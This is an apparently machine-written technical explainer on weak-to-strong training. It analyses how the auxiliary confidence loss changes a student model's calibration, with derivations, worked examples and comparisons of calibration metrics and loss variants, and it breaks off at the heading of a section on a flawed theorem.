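# Calibration and Overconfidence in Weak-to-Strong Training with Confidence Losses

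## What are weak-to-strong training, confidence losses and calibration?

In weak-to-strong training, a capable AI model learns from labels produced by a less capable one. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the set-up in December 2023 as a stand-in for a problem they expected later, when people would have to supervise models whose work they could not fully check. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of steering a language model, depends on human judges who can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they cannot, part of the training signal is wrong, and the result depends heavily on how the capable model responds to those errors.

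A confidence loss is an extra training term that rewards the model for being sure of its own answers, so that it can keep them when the labels disagree. This can make the model more accurate, but it also directly affects the probabilities the model reports. Other systems may rely on those probabilities, such as a filter that sends doubtful answers to a person or a program that scores another model's output. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives at 80% are right 80% of the time.

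### Supervisor, student and ceiling

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) compares three models on each task. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model fine-tuned on true labels. The strong student is a larger pretrained model fine-tuned on the supervisor's predictions. The ceiling is the same large pretrained model fine-tuned on true labels, and it represents what the student could do with perfect supervision.

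Their main tests used 22 public language datasets, converted to yes-or-no questions. For instance, a multiple-choice question became several items of the form "is this answer correct?" Correct and incorrect answers were equally common, so guessing scores 50%. They split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on the first half and had it label the second half for the student. Because the supervisor was not trained on the true answers to the items it labelled, it makes the same kinds of mistakes on them as it would on new material.

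The weak label *w* is the probability that the supervisor gives to a class, and *f* is the student's probability for the same class. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues kept *w* "soft", as a probability, so the student's target on a doubtful item might be 0.62. A "hard" label would round that to 1. Below, "plain weak-label training" means training *f* towards *w* with cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for classifiers, and no confidence term.

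Their headline score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. In a side experiment on image classification, the supervisor was right on 56.6% of images, the student on 60.7% and the ceiling on 63.7%. The student gained 4.1 points out of a possible 7.1, a PGR of about 0.58. A higher PGR doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate student. A second, larger student reached 64.2%, but its PGR was only about 0.42 because its ceiling was 74.9%.

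A bigger limitation of PGR for this report is that it doesn't measure calibration. PGR is computed here from accuracy, so it depends only on which answer the student picks. A student that gives every correct answer a probability of 0.51 gets the same PGR as one that gives every correct answer 0.99.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues still used PGR in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where they had a team of Claude agents try to raise it on a dataset of chat preferences, with two small Qwen models as supervisor and student. The agents reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best method that the human researchers tuned by hand. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better ideas on a production model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

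### Why add a confidence loss?

In plain weak-label training, the student learns to imitate the supervisor, and a capable student can imitate mistakes as well as right answers. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, it would reproduce the supervisor exactly, for a PGR of zero. Real training runs are short, so students copy the supervisor only in part. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their supervisors more frequently than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some errors. On the language tasks, stopping each run at its best point, as judged by true labels, would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. This isn't a usable method, because it needs the true labels, but it means that many students were better earlier in the run and got worse as they fitted the supervisor's errors.

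Their remedy, the auxiliary confidence loss, trains the student towards a mixture of the weak label and the student's own prediction, with that prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The rationale is that a large pretrained model already represents most of what the task requires, so training should draw on that knowledge where the labels are wrong. The loss is related to entropy minimisation, an older method that pushes a classifier towards decisive predictions on unlabelled data. The added term raised accuracy considerably on many of the language datasets, especially where the student was far larger than the supervisor. But the rationale concerns which answer the student gives, and doesn't address what happens to the probability attached to that answer.

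### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives the example of a diagnostic system. About 70% of the patients to whom it assigns a 70% chance of a disease should have it. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so one patient's outcome can't show whether the system is calibrated.

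There are two versions of the definition, and they can come apart. One concerns the probability of a fixed class: among items with *f* = *p*, a share *p* should belong to that class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use the other, which concerns confidence in whichever answer the model picks:

$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

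In a yes-or-no task, confidence is the larger of *f* and 1 − *f*, so it is never below 0.5. Suppose a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often at 0.8 confidence, and its "yes" answers are right 90% of the time and its "no" answers 70%. Together, these answers are right 80% of the time, so the model passes the test on confidence. It fails the test on class probabilities because it is underconfident when it answers "yes" and overconfident when it answers "no".

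A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident when the reverse is true. Guo and colleagues found that the larger image classifiers of their day were more accurate than older ones but also much more overconfident. The usual way to show overconfidence is a reliability diagram, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin. A calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may involve very few predictions.

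The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. It takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. In the first group, 45 are right, so accuracy is 0.75 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. In the second group, 24 are right, so accuracy is 0.6 and there is no gap. ECE weights each gap by the group's share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap, ECE alone can't show whether a model is overconfident. A model that was underconfident by the same amounts would also score 0.09.

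The Brier score and log loss are calculated from individual predictions, without bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Log loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. It equals cross-entropy against true labels. For the 100 answers above, the Brier score is 0.222 and the log loss is 0.662. The 15 wrong answers at 0.9 account for more than half of that log loss, because the penalty grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

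Both are proper losses, meaning that their expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probability. If an answer has a 75% chance of being right, expected squared error is lowest at an output of 0.75. Plain absolute error is not proper, because in the same case its expected value is lowest at an output of 1. A model trained on it would therefore learn to overstate its confidence.

Training with a proper loss can still produce a miscalibrated model, because the loss's guarantee holds only in expectation and training uses a finite sample. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further just by raising its confidence. In one of their runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting to log loss and its probabilities were getting worse.

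### Ranking answers, and rescaling them

Calibration differs from discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

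AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) includes a proof that any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves AUROC the same. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy and AUROC but very different ECEs.

The simplest such change is temperature scaling. A classifier's raw output is a logit, which in a yes-or-no task is *z* = log(*f* / (1 − *f*)). Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number *T* before turning it back into a probability. A *T* above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5, and a *T* below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. The sign of the logit stays the same, and so does every answer. With *T* = 2, the 60 answers at 0.9 move to 0.75 and the 40 at 0.6 move to 0.55:

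| Measure | As stated | After *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 69% |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ECE | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Brier score | 0.222 | 0.209 |
| Log loss | 0.662 | 0.609 |

The small ECE that remains comes from underconfidence. The answers at 0.6 needed no correction, but the single temperature made them slightly underconfident. In tasks with more than two classes, rescaling can also slightly change how items rank by confidence, because it changes how each item's probability is divided among the classes the model did not choose.

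In practice, one picks *T* by minimising log loss on held-out examples with true labels. For the hundred answers here, that gives a *T* of about 1.94. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace the idea to a 1958 test of calibration by the statistician David Cox. They also prove that, among methods that apply a linear transformation to the logits, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes a model's answers. The method is crude but works well. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%.

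*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) shows the same thing in language models that decide whether to flag content as unsafe, a yes-or-no task similar in form to the weak-to-strong ones. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and applying them cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decisions or the order of the items. The results also show that a model with lower calibration error can be worse at ranking items by how likely its decisions are to be correct. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, but setting aside the half of the items it was least confident about lowered its error rate by only 7 percentage points, the smallest gain of the six. Mistral-7B had a higher ECE and gained nearly twice as much.

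Temperature scaling needs true labels, which are scarce in weak-to-strong settings. A temperature fitted on one dataset also often fails on another, as Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*.

### Where ECE misleads

ECE is the most widely reported measure of calibration, but it has known faults, including its reliance on bins. Errors inside a bin can cancel. If half the answers in a bin are stated at 0.81 confidence and are right 89% of the time, and the other half are stated at 0.89 and are right 81% of the time, the bin shows no gap between average confidence and accuracy. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes ECE as a biased estimate of the true error that depends strongly on the number of bins. The problem is worse when confidence clusters at a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a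 broad multiple-choice exam, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins, because the model nearly always stated a confidence of 90, 95 or 100. The predictions of a student that training has pushed towards 0 and 1 would probably cluster in a similar way, so small differences in ECE between such students deserve little weight.

Using finer bins does not solve this problem. Chatterjee and Barber explain that no method can reliably estimate the exact, unbinned error without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence. They propose comparing each prediction with its nearest neighbour in confidence, which gives an estimate that on average does not overstate the error.

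ECE's other fault is that it misses rare but extreme overconfidence. It treats a gap of 0.05 the same at a confidence of 0.55 as at 0.95, though in the second case the model is wrong twice as often as its confidence implies. Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR), which sums 1 / (1 − confidence) over the wrong answers and divides by the total number of answers. A calibrated model should have a CSR near 1. For the 100 answers above, the CSR is (15 / 0.1 + 16 / 0.4) / 100 = 1.9, which means that a calibrated model would need about 1.9 times as many answers to produce these errors by chance.

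If one wrong answer among 1,000 has a confidence of 0.99999, it can add at most 0.001 to ECE, but it adds 100 to the CSR. Such extreme overconfidence also occurs on real data. Martin-Maroto and colleagues tried isotonic regression, a flexible recalibration method that fits a rising step function to the data, on fifteen datasets. By their test, 11 of the 15 had risky levels of overconfidence after isotonic regression, compared with 6 without recalibration, because the top and bottom steps can assign probabilities of exactly 1 or 0.

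The CSR also has a drawback, which is most serious for the kind of very confident model that a confidence loss might produce. It is undefined at a confidence of exactly 1 and very noisy just below that. In simulations with perfectly calibrated predictions clustered near 1, the CSR had an expected value of 1, but its standard deviation averaged more than 10. A high CSR from a very confident student could therefore reflect real miscalibration or just one unlucky answer.

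## How does a confidence loss change the probabilities a student reports?

The auxiliary confidence loss is simple enough that its effect on a single probability is a matter of algebra. Burns and colleagues define it as a weighted sum of two cross-entropies. One compares the student's prediction *f* with the weak label *w*, as in plain weak-label training. The other compares *f* with *h*, the student's own prediction after hardening, which is 1 if *f* lies above a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise:

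$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, h)$$

Here CE(*f*, *y*) = −*y* log *f* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *f*), and α is the confidence weight. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the two terms collapse into one:

$$L = \text{CE}\bigl(f,\ (1-\alpha)w + \alpha h\bigr)$$

The student therefore trains on an edited label. When α is 0.5 and the student leans towards "yes", a supervisor's probability of 0.6 for "yes" becomes a label of 0.8.

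Burns and colleagues let α reach 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. They raised it linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training, so the weak labels dominated while the student was still learning the task. They also reset *t* for every batch so that exactly half the batch lay above it. This builds the even balance of their datasets into the training. Without the moving threshold, a student could satisfy the confidence term by giving every item the same answer. The threshold made little difference for most models and datasets but helped significantly in a few cases.

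They note that on data with a different class balance, the share of items above the threshold should be estimated from the weak labels. If 80% of the items are "yes" and the threshold stays at the median, at least 30% of all items are "yes" items with *h* = 0, and the loss pushes the student to assign high probability to the wrong answer on those items.

The research group EleutherAI fed its student one example at a time, so it used the median of the last 32 predictions as the threshold. It set α to 0.5. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates the original formula unchanged, as the standard method for closing the gap to the ceiling. Reed, Lee and colleagues had already used the basic idea in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (2014), where they trained image models on faulty labels by mixing each label with the model's current prediction.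 They warned that too much scepticism about the labels could produce a "delusional agent".

### Where a single prediction settles

Suppose the student could set its prediction for one training item freely, without affecting any other item. Write *f* in terms of its logit *z*, as in temperature scaling. The slope of the loss is then

$$\frac{dL}{dz} = f - \bigl[(1-\alpha)w + \alpha h\bigr]$$

The rounding step is flat on either side of the threshold, so *h* adds nothing to this slope as *f* changes. Training lowers *f* when it is above the edited label and raises it when it is below, and it comes to rest at

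$$f^* = (1-\alpha)w + \alpha h$$

If the weak label is 0.6, the prediction settles at 0.60 under plain weak-label training (α = 0). With α = 0.75, it settles at 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 = 0.90 if *h* is 1, and at 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 if *h* is 0. Both values are stable with a threshold of 0.5, so a student that starts out leaning towards "yes" ends at 0.90 and one leaning towards "no" ends at 0.15, even though both trained on the same weak label.

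It is easier to see what this does to confidence by writing *v* for the probability that the weak label gives to whichever class the student picks. The student's confidence in its answer is then

$$c = \alpha + (1-\alpha)v$$

At α = 0.75, no prediction can fall between 0.25 and 0.75, so the student's confidence is at least 0.75 however doubtful the item. Above that floor, differences between weak labels shrink to a quarter of their size, so labels of 0.6 and 0.9 become predictions of 0.90 and 0.975. At α = 0.5, no range is excluded, but a prediction can reach 0.5 only if the supervisor is completely certain and the student disagrees.

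If the student's answers stay the same, changing α doesn't change their ranking by confidence or the AUROC, because *c* always rises with *v*. The ranking comes entirely from the weak label, which supports some of the student's answers more than others, while the confidence term adds the same push to every item.

The formula also shows when a weak label can no longer change the student's answer. A student that answers "no" can keep that answer as long as (1 − α)*w* is no more than 0.5. For *w* = 0.6, this happens once α passes about 0.17. At α = 0.5, the condition holds for every weak label, including a label of 1. With the settings for the largest students, α reaches 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. From then on, in this simplified picture, each answer is fixed and only its confidence can change. So the confidence term does not itself correct any answers, but it can preserve the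 student's existing answer, right or wrong, when the weak label disagrees. This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that students trained with the loss drifted less towards the supervisor's errors later in training.

### How far real students depart from this

A real student computes all its predictions from one set of weights, so a step that raises one prediction moves many others. The simplest case is a group of items that the student can't tell apart, which must all get the same *f*. Suppose 70% of them have a weak label of 0.9 and the other 30% have 0.2. The resting point then depends on the average label, which is 0.69. Plain training settles at that average, while training with α = 0.75 settles at about 0.92 if the student leans towards "yes". If all the items are "yes", the student corrects the supervisor's mistakes under both kinds of training, and the confidence loss only raises its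 reported probability from 0.69 to 0.92.

When items are neither fully separate nor fully tied, as is the case for most, individual predictions can end up inside the forbidden range. The batch threshold can also put them there. Burns and colleagues used batches of 32 on the language tasks. Even with balanced data, a random batch of 32 rarely contains exactly 16 correct answers. The count is off by about 2.2 on average, so about 7% of the hardened targets would be wrong even for a student that ranked every item perfectly. These errors fall on items near the threshold, which may get *h* = 1 in one batch and *h* = 0 in the next, so their average target can lie anywhere in the middle.

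Training also stops early. The language-task students saw each example at most twice, and Burns and colleagues chose the stopping point by agreement with held-out weak labels. The probabilities that matter in use are for new items, which have no weak label and no *h*. The derivation gives the direction of the push and its relative strength at different weights. A real student is likely to make fewer predictions in the middle and more near 0 and 1, rather than leave an empty gap with sharp edges at 0.25 and 0.75.

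### Why the student's prediction is rounded

A detail of the code determines whether mixing the weak label with the student's unrounded probability has any effect, though this may seem like a gentler alternative to rounding.

If the software treats the student's probability in the target as a fixed number, the target is (1 − α)*w* + α*f* and the slope becomes

$$f - (1-\alpha)w - \alpha f = (1-\alpha)(f - w)$$

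The student's own term cancels out because a prediction always matches itself. This leaves plain weak-label training with a smaller step size, so the prediction settles at *w* for any α below 1.

If the software instead lets the gradient flow through the target, the extra term is CE(*f*, *f*), which is the entropy of the prediction:

$$H(f) = -f\log f - (1-f)\log(1-f)$$

A binary prediction's entropy is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so minimising it pushes the prediction away from 0.5. Reed and colleagues noted that their "soft" bootstrapping is equivalent to adding an entropy penalty, and EleutherAI makes the same point about weak-to-strong training.

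The entropy penalty behaves differently from the hardened version. When the weak label is exactly 0.5, the loss is flat at *f* = 0.5, and its curvature there is (1 − 2α)/4. For α below one half, the curvature is positive, so the prediction stays at 0.5. At exactly one half, the curvature is zero, but higher-order terms still hold the prediction in place. Above one half, 0.5 becomes unstable and the prediction moves to one of two confident values, which are about 0.94 and 0.06 at α = 0.75. The student then ends up almost certain even though the weak label is evenly split, and the side of 0.5 it was already leaning toward determines which value it reaches.

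The hardened loss does this at any positive α. A weak label of 0.5 with α = 0.1 already ends at 0.55 or 0.45. Here is where a weak label of 0.6 ends up under each method, with a threshold of 0.5:

| What joins the weak label in the loss | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened prediction | 0.80 or 0.30 | 0.90 or 0.15 |
| Soft prediction, no gradient through the target | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Soft prediction, gradient through the target (entropy penalty) | 0.82 | 0.96 or 0.08 |

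At α = 0.5, the two working methods, the hardened loss and the entropy penalty, make the student about equally confident when it agrees with the supervisor. But only the hardened loss lets the student keep a different answer. The entropy penalty pulls a student that starts at a probability of 0.2 up to 0.82. At α = 0.75, the entropy penalty also lets the student disagree, and it makes the student more confident than the hardened loss does, whether or not the student agrees with the supervisor.

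Reed and colleagues link the soft and hard versions through a temperature *T* that multiplies the logits of the self-generated target (in temperature scaling, *T* divides them). *T* = 1 gives the soft target and an infinite *T* gives the hard one. They tested only these two extremes. With no gradient through the target, a calculation like the one above shows that the student still reports 0.5 for a weak label of 0.5 as long as α*T* is at most 1. A moderately sharpened target would therefore leave the most doubtful labels unchanged, unlike the hard target.

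The size of α matters as much as the form of the loss. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019) reports that the soft version of Reed and colleagues' loss gave the model's own prediction a weight of 0.05. With that weight, an entropy penalty would lead a student to report about 0.605 for a weak label of 0.6. Burns and colleagues put up to 15 times as much weight on the student's prediction.

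### Why the loss does not reward honest probabilities

Cross-entropy against true labels is a proper loss, so its expected value is lowest when the student reports the true probabilities. Plain weak-label training uses the same formula, but it is proper only with respect to the weak labels. The student minimizes this loss by reporting *w*, which equals the true probability only if the supervisor's labels are accurate as probabilities.

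The confidence term makes a student overconfident even when the labels are perfect. Suppose the labels are true outcomes, and items of a certain kind are "yes" 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the student's prediction for these items settles at 0.70. With α = 0.75 and a student that leans towards "yes", it settles at 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 = 0.925. The confidence term alone causes this overstatement, so more data wouldn't remove it.

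The added confidence is justified only if the student's answer carries information that the weak label lacks. Burns and colleagues found their weak labels "typically well-calibrated". If the student has no information beyond such a label, an answer to which the label gives a probability of 0.6 is right 60% of the time, but the student gives it 0.90. In general, such a student's probability is too high by α(1 − *v*).

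If the student is more accurate than its supervisor, the confidence loss can give probabilities close to the ones that would be justified. Suppose the student's answers are right 90% of the time, its errors are independent of the supervisor's, and the two classes are equally common. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds from the two sources. For a weak label of 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1, a student answer of "yes" raises the probability to 0.93 and an answer of "no" lowers it to 0.14. The confidence loss at α = 0.75 gives 0.90 and 0.15.

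Bayes' rule and the confidence loss disagree when the supervisor is sure. If the weak label is 0.99 and the same student answers "no", Bayes' rule gives "yes" a probability of 0.92, while the confidence loss gives it 0.25. The confidence loss takes a weighted average, which limits the influence of even the strongest label, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies odds, which have no upper limit. The Bayes calculation also treats the student's and supervisor's errors as independent. Students pick up some of their supervisors' mistakes, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than the calculation assumes.

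### Overconfidence, or underconfidence put right?

A confidence loss makes a student more confident. Whether it makes the student *over*confident depends on how accurate the student is. The following numbers are a worked illustration, not measurements. Suppose the weak labels give an average probability of 0.6 to the class that the student picks. By the formula above, its mean confidence is 0.60 under plain training, 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 0.90 at α = 0.75. (For plain training this assumes that the student never picks a class to which the weak label gives less than half.) Now compare a student that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 75% of the time, holding their answers fixed:

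| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Confidence minus accuracy, 90% student | −30 points | −10 points | 0 |
| Confidence minus accuracy, 75% student | −15 points | +5 points | +15 points |
| Log loss, 90% student | 0.551 | 0.362 | 0.325 |
| Log loss, 75% student | 0.612 | 0.570 | 0.655 |

The log losses are calculated as if every answer had the mean confidence. Under plain training, both students are underconfident because they learn to reproduce their supervisor's uncertainty about answers that they mostly get right. At α = 0.75, the better student's confidence matches its accuracy. The other student is now as overconfident as it was underconfident under plain training, and its log loss is worse.

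For a student with accuracy *A* and mean weak-label support *v̄*, the tipping point is

$$\alpha = \frac{A - \bar v}{1 - \bar v}$$

Any weight above the tipping point makes the student overconfident on average. In the illustration, the tipping point is 0.75 for the better student and 0.375 for the other. A student that is right only as often as the weak labels suggest has a tipping point of zero, so any confidence term makes it overconfident on average.

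The loss does not adjust α to this value. Burns and colleagues set α by the size of the student and used the same rule on all 22 language datasets, though accuracy varied among them. If real students behave anything like the simplified ones, a single weight would leave some underconfident and make others overconfident. Computing the tipping point also requires the student's accuracy, which people don't know when they can't check the answers.

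A student can be miscalibrated even when its average confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose half of the better student's answers have weak-label support of 0.8 and the other half 0.4. At α = 0.75, their confidences are 0.95 and 0.85, which average 0.90. If the first half are right 99% of the time and the second half 81%, overall accuracy is also 90%, but ECE is 0.04. The student is underconfident in the answers with more weak-label support and overconfident in the others. The floor on confidence also causes overconfidence on hard items. On a subset where the student is right 60% of the time, its confidence still can't fall below 75%.

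### The case for confident students

There is a theoretical argument that confidence is good for the student. It comes from Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, who derive an upper limit on the student's expected loss against the truth. For cross-entropy and a yes-or-no task it reads

$$\text{loss}_{\text{student}} \le \text{loss}_{\text{supervisor}} - R(f,w) + H(f) + \varepsilon$$

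where *H* is the entropy of the student's prediction, ε is a residual and

$$R(f,w) = -f\log w - (1-f)\log(1-w)$$

is the reverse cross-entropy, in which the student's probabilities and the supervisor's have swapped places. All the terms are averages over inputs and over the randomness of training. Since entropy appears with a plus sign, Xu and colleagues conclude that reducing it favours a student that outperforms its supervisor, and they cite the auxiliary confidence loss as an example of doing so. Earlier results of this kind required the set of possible students to be convex, which rules out most real classifiers. Theirs doesn't, so the argument does apply to the kind of model in question.

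But entropy can't be changed on its own. *R* − *H* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student from the supervisor, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Under the inequality, the student therefore improves on the supervisor by at least this divergence minus the residual. When the weak label is 0.6, moving the student's prediction from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts its entropy from 0.673 to 0.325 and raises the divergence from 0 to 0.226. If the true answer is "yes", the student's log loss is then 0.105, compared with the supervisor's 0.511. If the true answer is "no", the student's loss is 2.303, compared with 0.916. The entropy and divergence are the same in both cases. If every case were like the second, the inequality could hold only if the residual were at least 1.61, several times the divergence.

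The residual is the product of two distances. One is the typical distance between the student's predictions and the truth, which grows when the student is confident and wrong. The other is the distance, in log-probabilities, between the student and what Xu and colleagues call its posterior mean teacher, roughly the average of all the supervisors that could have led to this student. This second distance can grow without limit as predictions approach 0 or 1. Lowering entropy can therefore raise the residual, and the inequality alone does not determine which effect is larger. For a simple regression model with squared loss, Xu and colleagues prove that the residual vanishes as the student becomes very large. They leave the question open for cross-entropy.

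The loss in their inequality is log loss, which penalises false confidence heavily. So the argument doesn't imply that overconfidence is harmless, and it fits the illustration above quite well. With uniform confidence, raising α from 0 to 0.75 lowers both students' entropy by the same amount, but it lowers the log loss of the 90% student and raises that of the 75% student. Lower entropy helps when it corrects underconfidence, and the inequality includes no test for whether it does.

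Their experiments don't settle the question, because the comparison of loss functions reports only accuracy. The auxiliary confidence loss was not the most accurate for any of the 12 combinations of models and dataset in the main comparison. Their formula also raises the weight on the weak labels from 0 during warm-up, whereas Burns and colleagues raise the weight on the student's own prediction. This may be a notation error. If the code follows the formula, however, the students began by training on their own predictions before learning from the weak labels, and the comparison is less informative about the original method.

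### Other ways to make a student confident

Burns and colleagues also tried two simpler penalties that push the student's probability *p* away from 0.5. One is the negative squared distance, −(*p* − 0.5)², which pushes less hard than entropy. If it were mixed with the weak-label loss in the same proportions as before, the student's probability for a weak label of 0.6 would be 0.68 at α = 0.5 and 0.86 at α = 0.75. The other is an entropy penalty, but they print it with the wrong sign, as *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). Minimising that expression would make the student less confident, because it is lowest at *p* = 0.5. Their stated purpose makes clear that they meant the reverse.

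Both penalties helped in early experiments that trained only a final layer on top of a frozen model. With full fine-tuning, they generally did worse than the hardened loss, and they gave negative results when one class was much more common or the researchers left out the rebalancing. This is expected, because a student can satisfy either penalty perfectly by answering "yes" to everything with great confidence.

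Another variant multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each class, rescales the products to sum to 1 and uses them as a fixed target. This resembles the Bayesian combination described earlier, except that repeated training counts the same weak label many times. In logits, the target is the student's current value plus the supervisor's. Unless the weak label is exactly 0.5, the target is therefore always further toward the supervisor's side than the prediction. A freely adjustable prediction never settles and moves toward certainty in the class the supervisor favors, even if the weak label is only 0.51. Burns and colleagues report that the product loss beat plain training on two language tasks but did much worse than their main loss. Replacing the product with a geometric mean gave no boost. This may be because the target is then halfway between the two logits, so the prediction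 settles at *w*, exactly as in plain training.

Xu and colleagues favour training on the reverse cross-entropy *R*. Its slope with respect to *f* is log((1 − *w*)/*w*), which doesn't depend on *f*. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the student matches the weak label, but *R* keeps falling until the prediction reaches 0 or 1. *R* equals the divergence from the supervisor plus a full-strength entropy penalty. Xu and colleagues present the constant slope as an advantage, because the student still learns when the supervisor is very unsure. In their tests, accuracy held up even after they shrank every weak label to within 0.0005 of 0.5. For calibration, the same property is a serious drawback. Labels of 0.51 and 0.99 both drive the prediction to 1, so the supervisor's confidence affects only how fast the student gets there.

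Mixing reverse cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy reduces this effect. With equal weights, a weak label of 0.6 leads to a prediction of about 0.69, and stronger labels still produce stronger predictions. The method that Xu and colleagues propose instead applies reverse cross-entropy only to the 5% to 30% of items with the least confident weak labels, and ordinary cross-entropy to the rest. If the student's predictions could be adjusted freely, a weak label of 0.52 would then lead to a prediction of 1, while a label of 0.80 would lead to a prediction of 0.80. The student would be most confident about the items on which its supervisor was least confident, so its confidence might be a poor guide to which answers need checking, and temperature scaling couldn't correct the order.

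A similar reversal could occur with per-example weights. After each pass through the data, *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* uses each item's loss to estimate how likely its label is to be wrong, and sets the item's α to that estimate. The student keeps labels that look clean and overrides ones that look faulty. The method was designed for image datasets with hard labels. With soft weak labels, it could make the student more confident where it contradicts the supervisor than where the two agree. Suppose the student agrees with a label that supports its answer at 0.8, and α is 0.05. Its confidence is 0.81. If it rejects a label that supports its answer at only 0.2, and α is 0.95, its confidence is 0.96.

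EleutherAI tested a "confidence-window" loss, which is plain cross-entropy except that it skips any item on which the student's prediction is further from 0.5 than a set limit. EleutherAI took this limit from the median confidence of the weak labels. Once a prediction leaves the window, only training on other items can move it. A freely adjustable prediction would settle at its weak label *w* if *w* lay inside the window, and just past the window's edge if *w* lay beyond it. Unlike the other variants, this loss would protect the student's confident answers from wrong labels without making them more confident.

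## How much of its calibration does a student inherit from its supervisor?

Plain weak-label training pulls the student's probabilities towards the weak labels, so one would expect the student to pick up the supervisor's calibration along with its answers. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem to this effect and measures calibration in small language models. The theorem is wrong as stated, though part of it holds. The measurements are useful but cover only plain training, without a confidence loss.

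### The theorem

The theorem concerns the marginal calibration error, or MCE. For each class, it takes the gap between the probability a model states and the share of items with that stated probability that really belong to the class. It averages these gaps over all items and adds up the classes:

$$\text{MCE}(f) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f_i - P(y_i = 1 \mid f_i)\bigr|$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the model's probability for class *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the item belongs to that class. In a yes-or-no task, the two classes have the same gap, so MCE is twice the unbinned, class-probability version of ECE.

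The other ingredient is *d*, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions. For one yes-or-no item with weak label *w* and student prediction *f*, the divergence is

$$w\log\frac{w}{f} + (1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-f}$$

It is zero when the student matches the label. The supervisor's probabilities come first here, whereas the divergence in Xu and colleagues' inequality has the student's first. This order is the one that plain training minimises, because it equals the cross-entropy minus a term that the student can't affect. The theorem is then

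$$\bigl|\text{MCE}(\text{student}) - \text{MCE}(\text{supervisor})\bigr| \le 2\sqrt{1-e^{-d}}$$

In the proof, Yao and colleagues first write each model's MCE as its average distance from the true probability that each item is a "yes". By the triangle inequality, two models' distances from the same target can't differ by more than the distance between the models. That distance is twice the total variation, which for one yes-or-no item is |*f* − *w*|. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then limits the total variation on each item to √(1 − e^(−KL)), where KL is the item's divergence. Because this expression is concave, Jensen's inequality limits its average over items to √(1 − e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the average divergence.

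### Where the proof breaks

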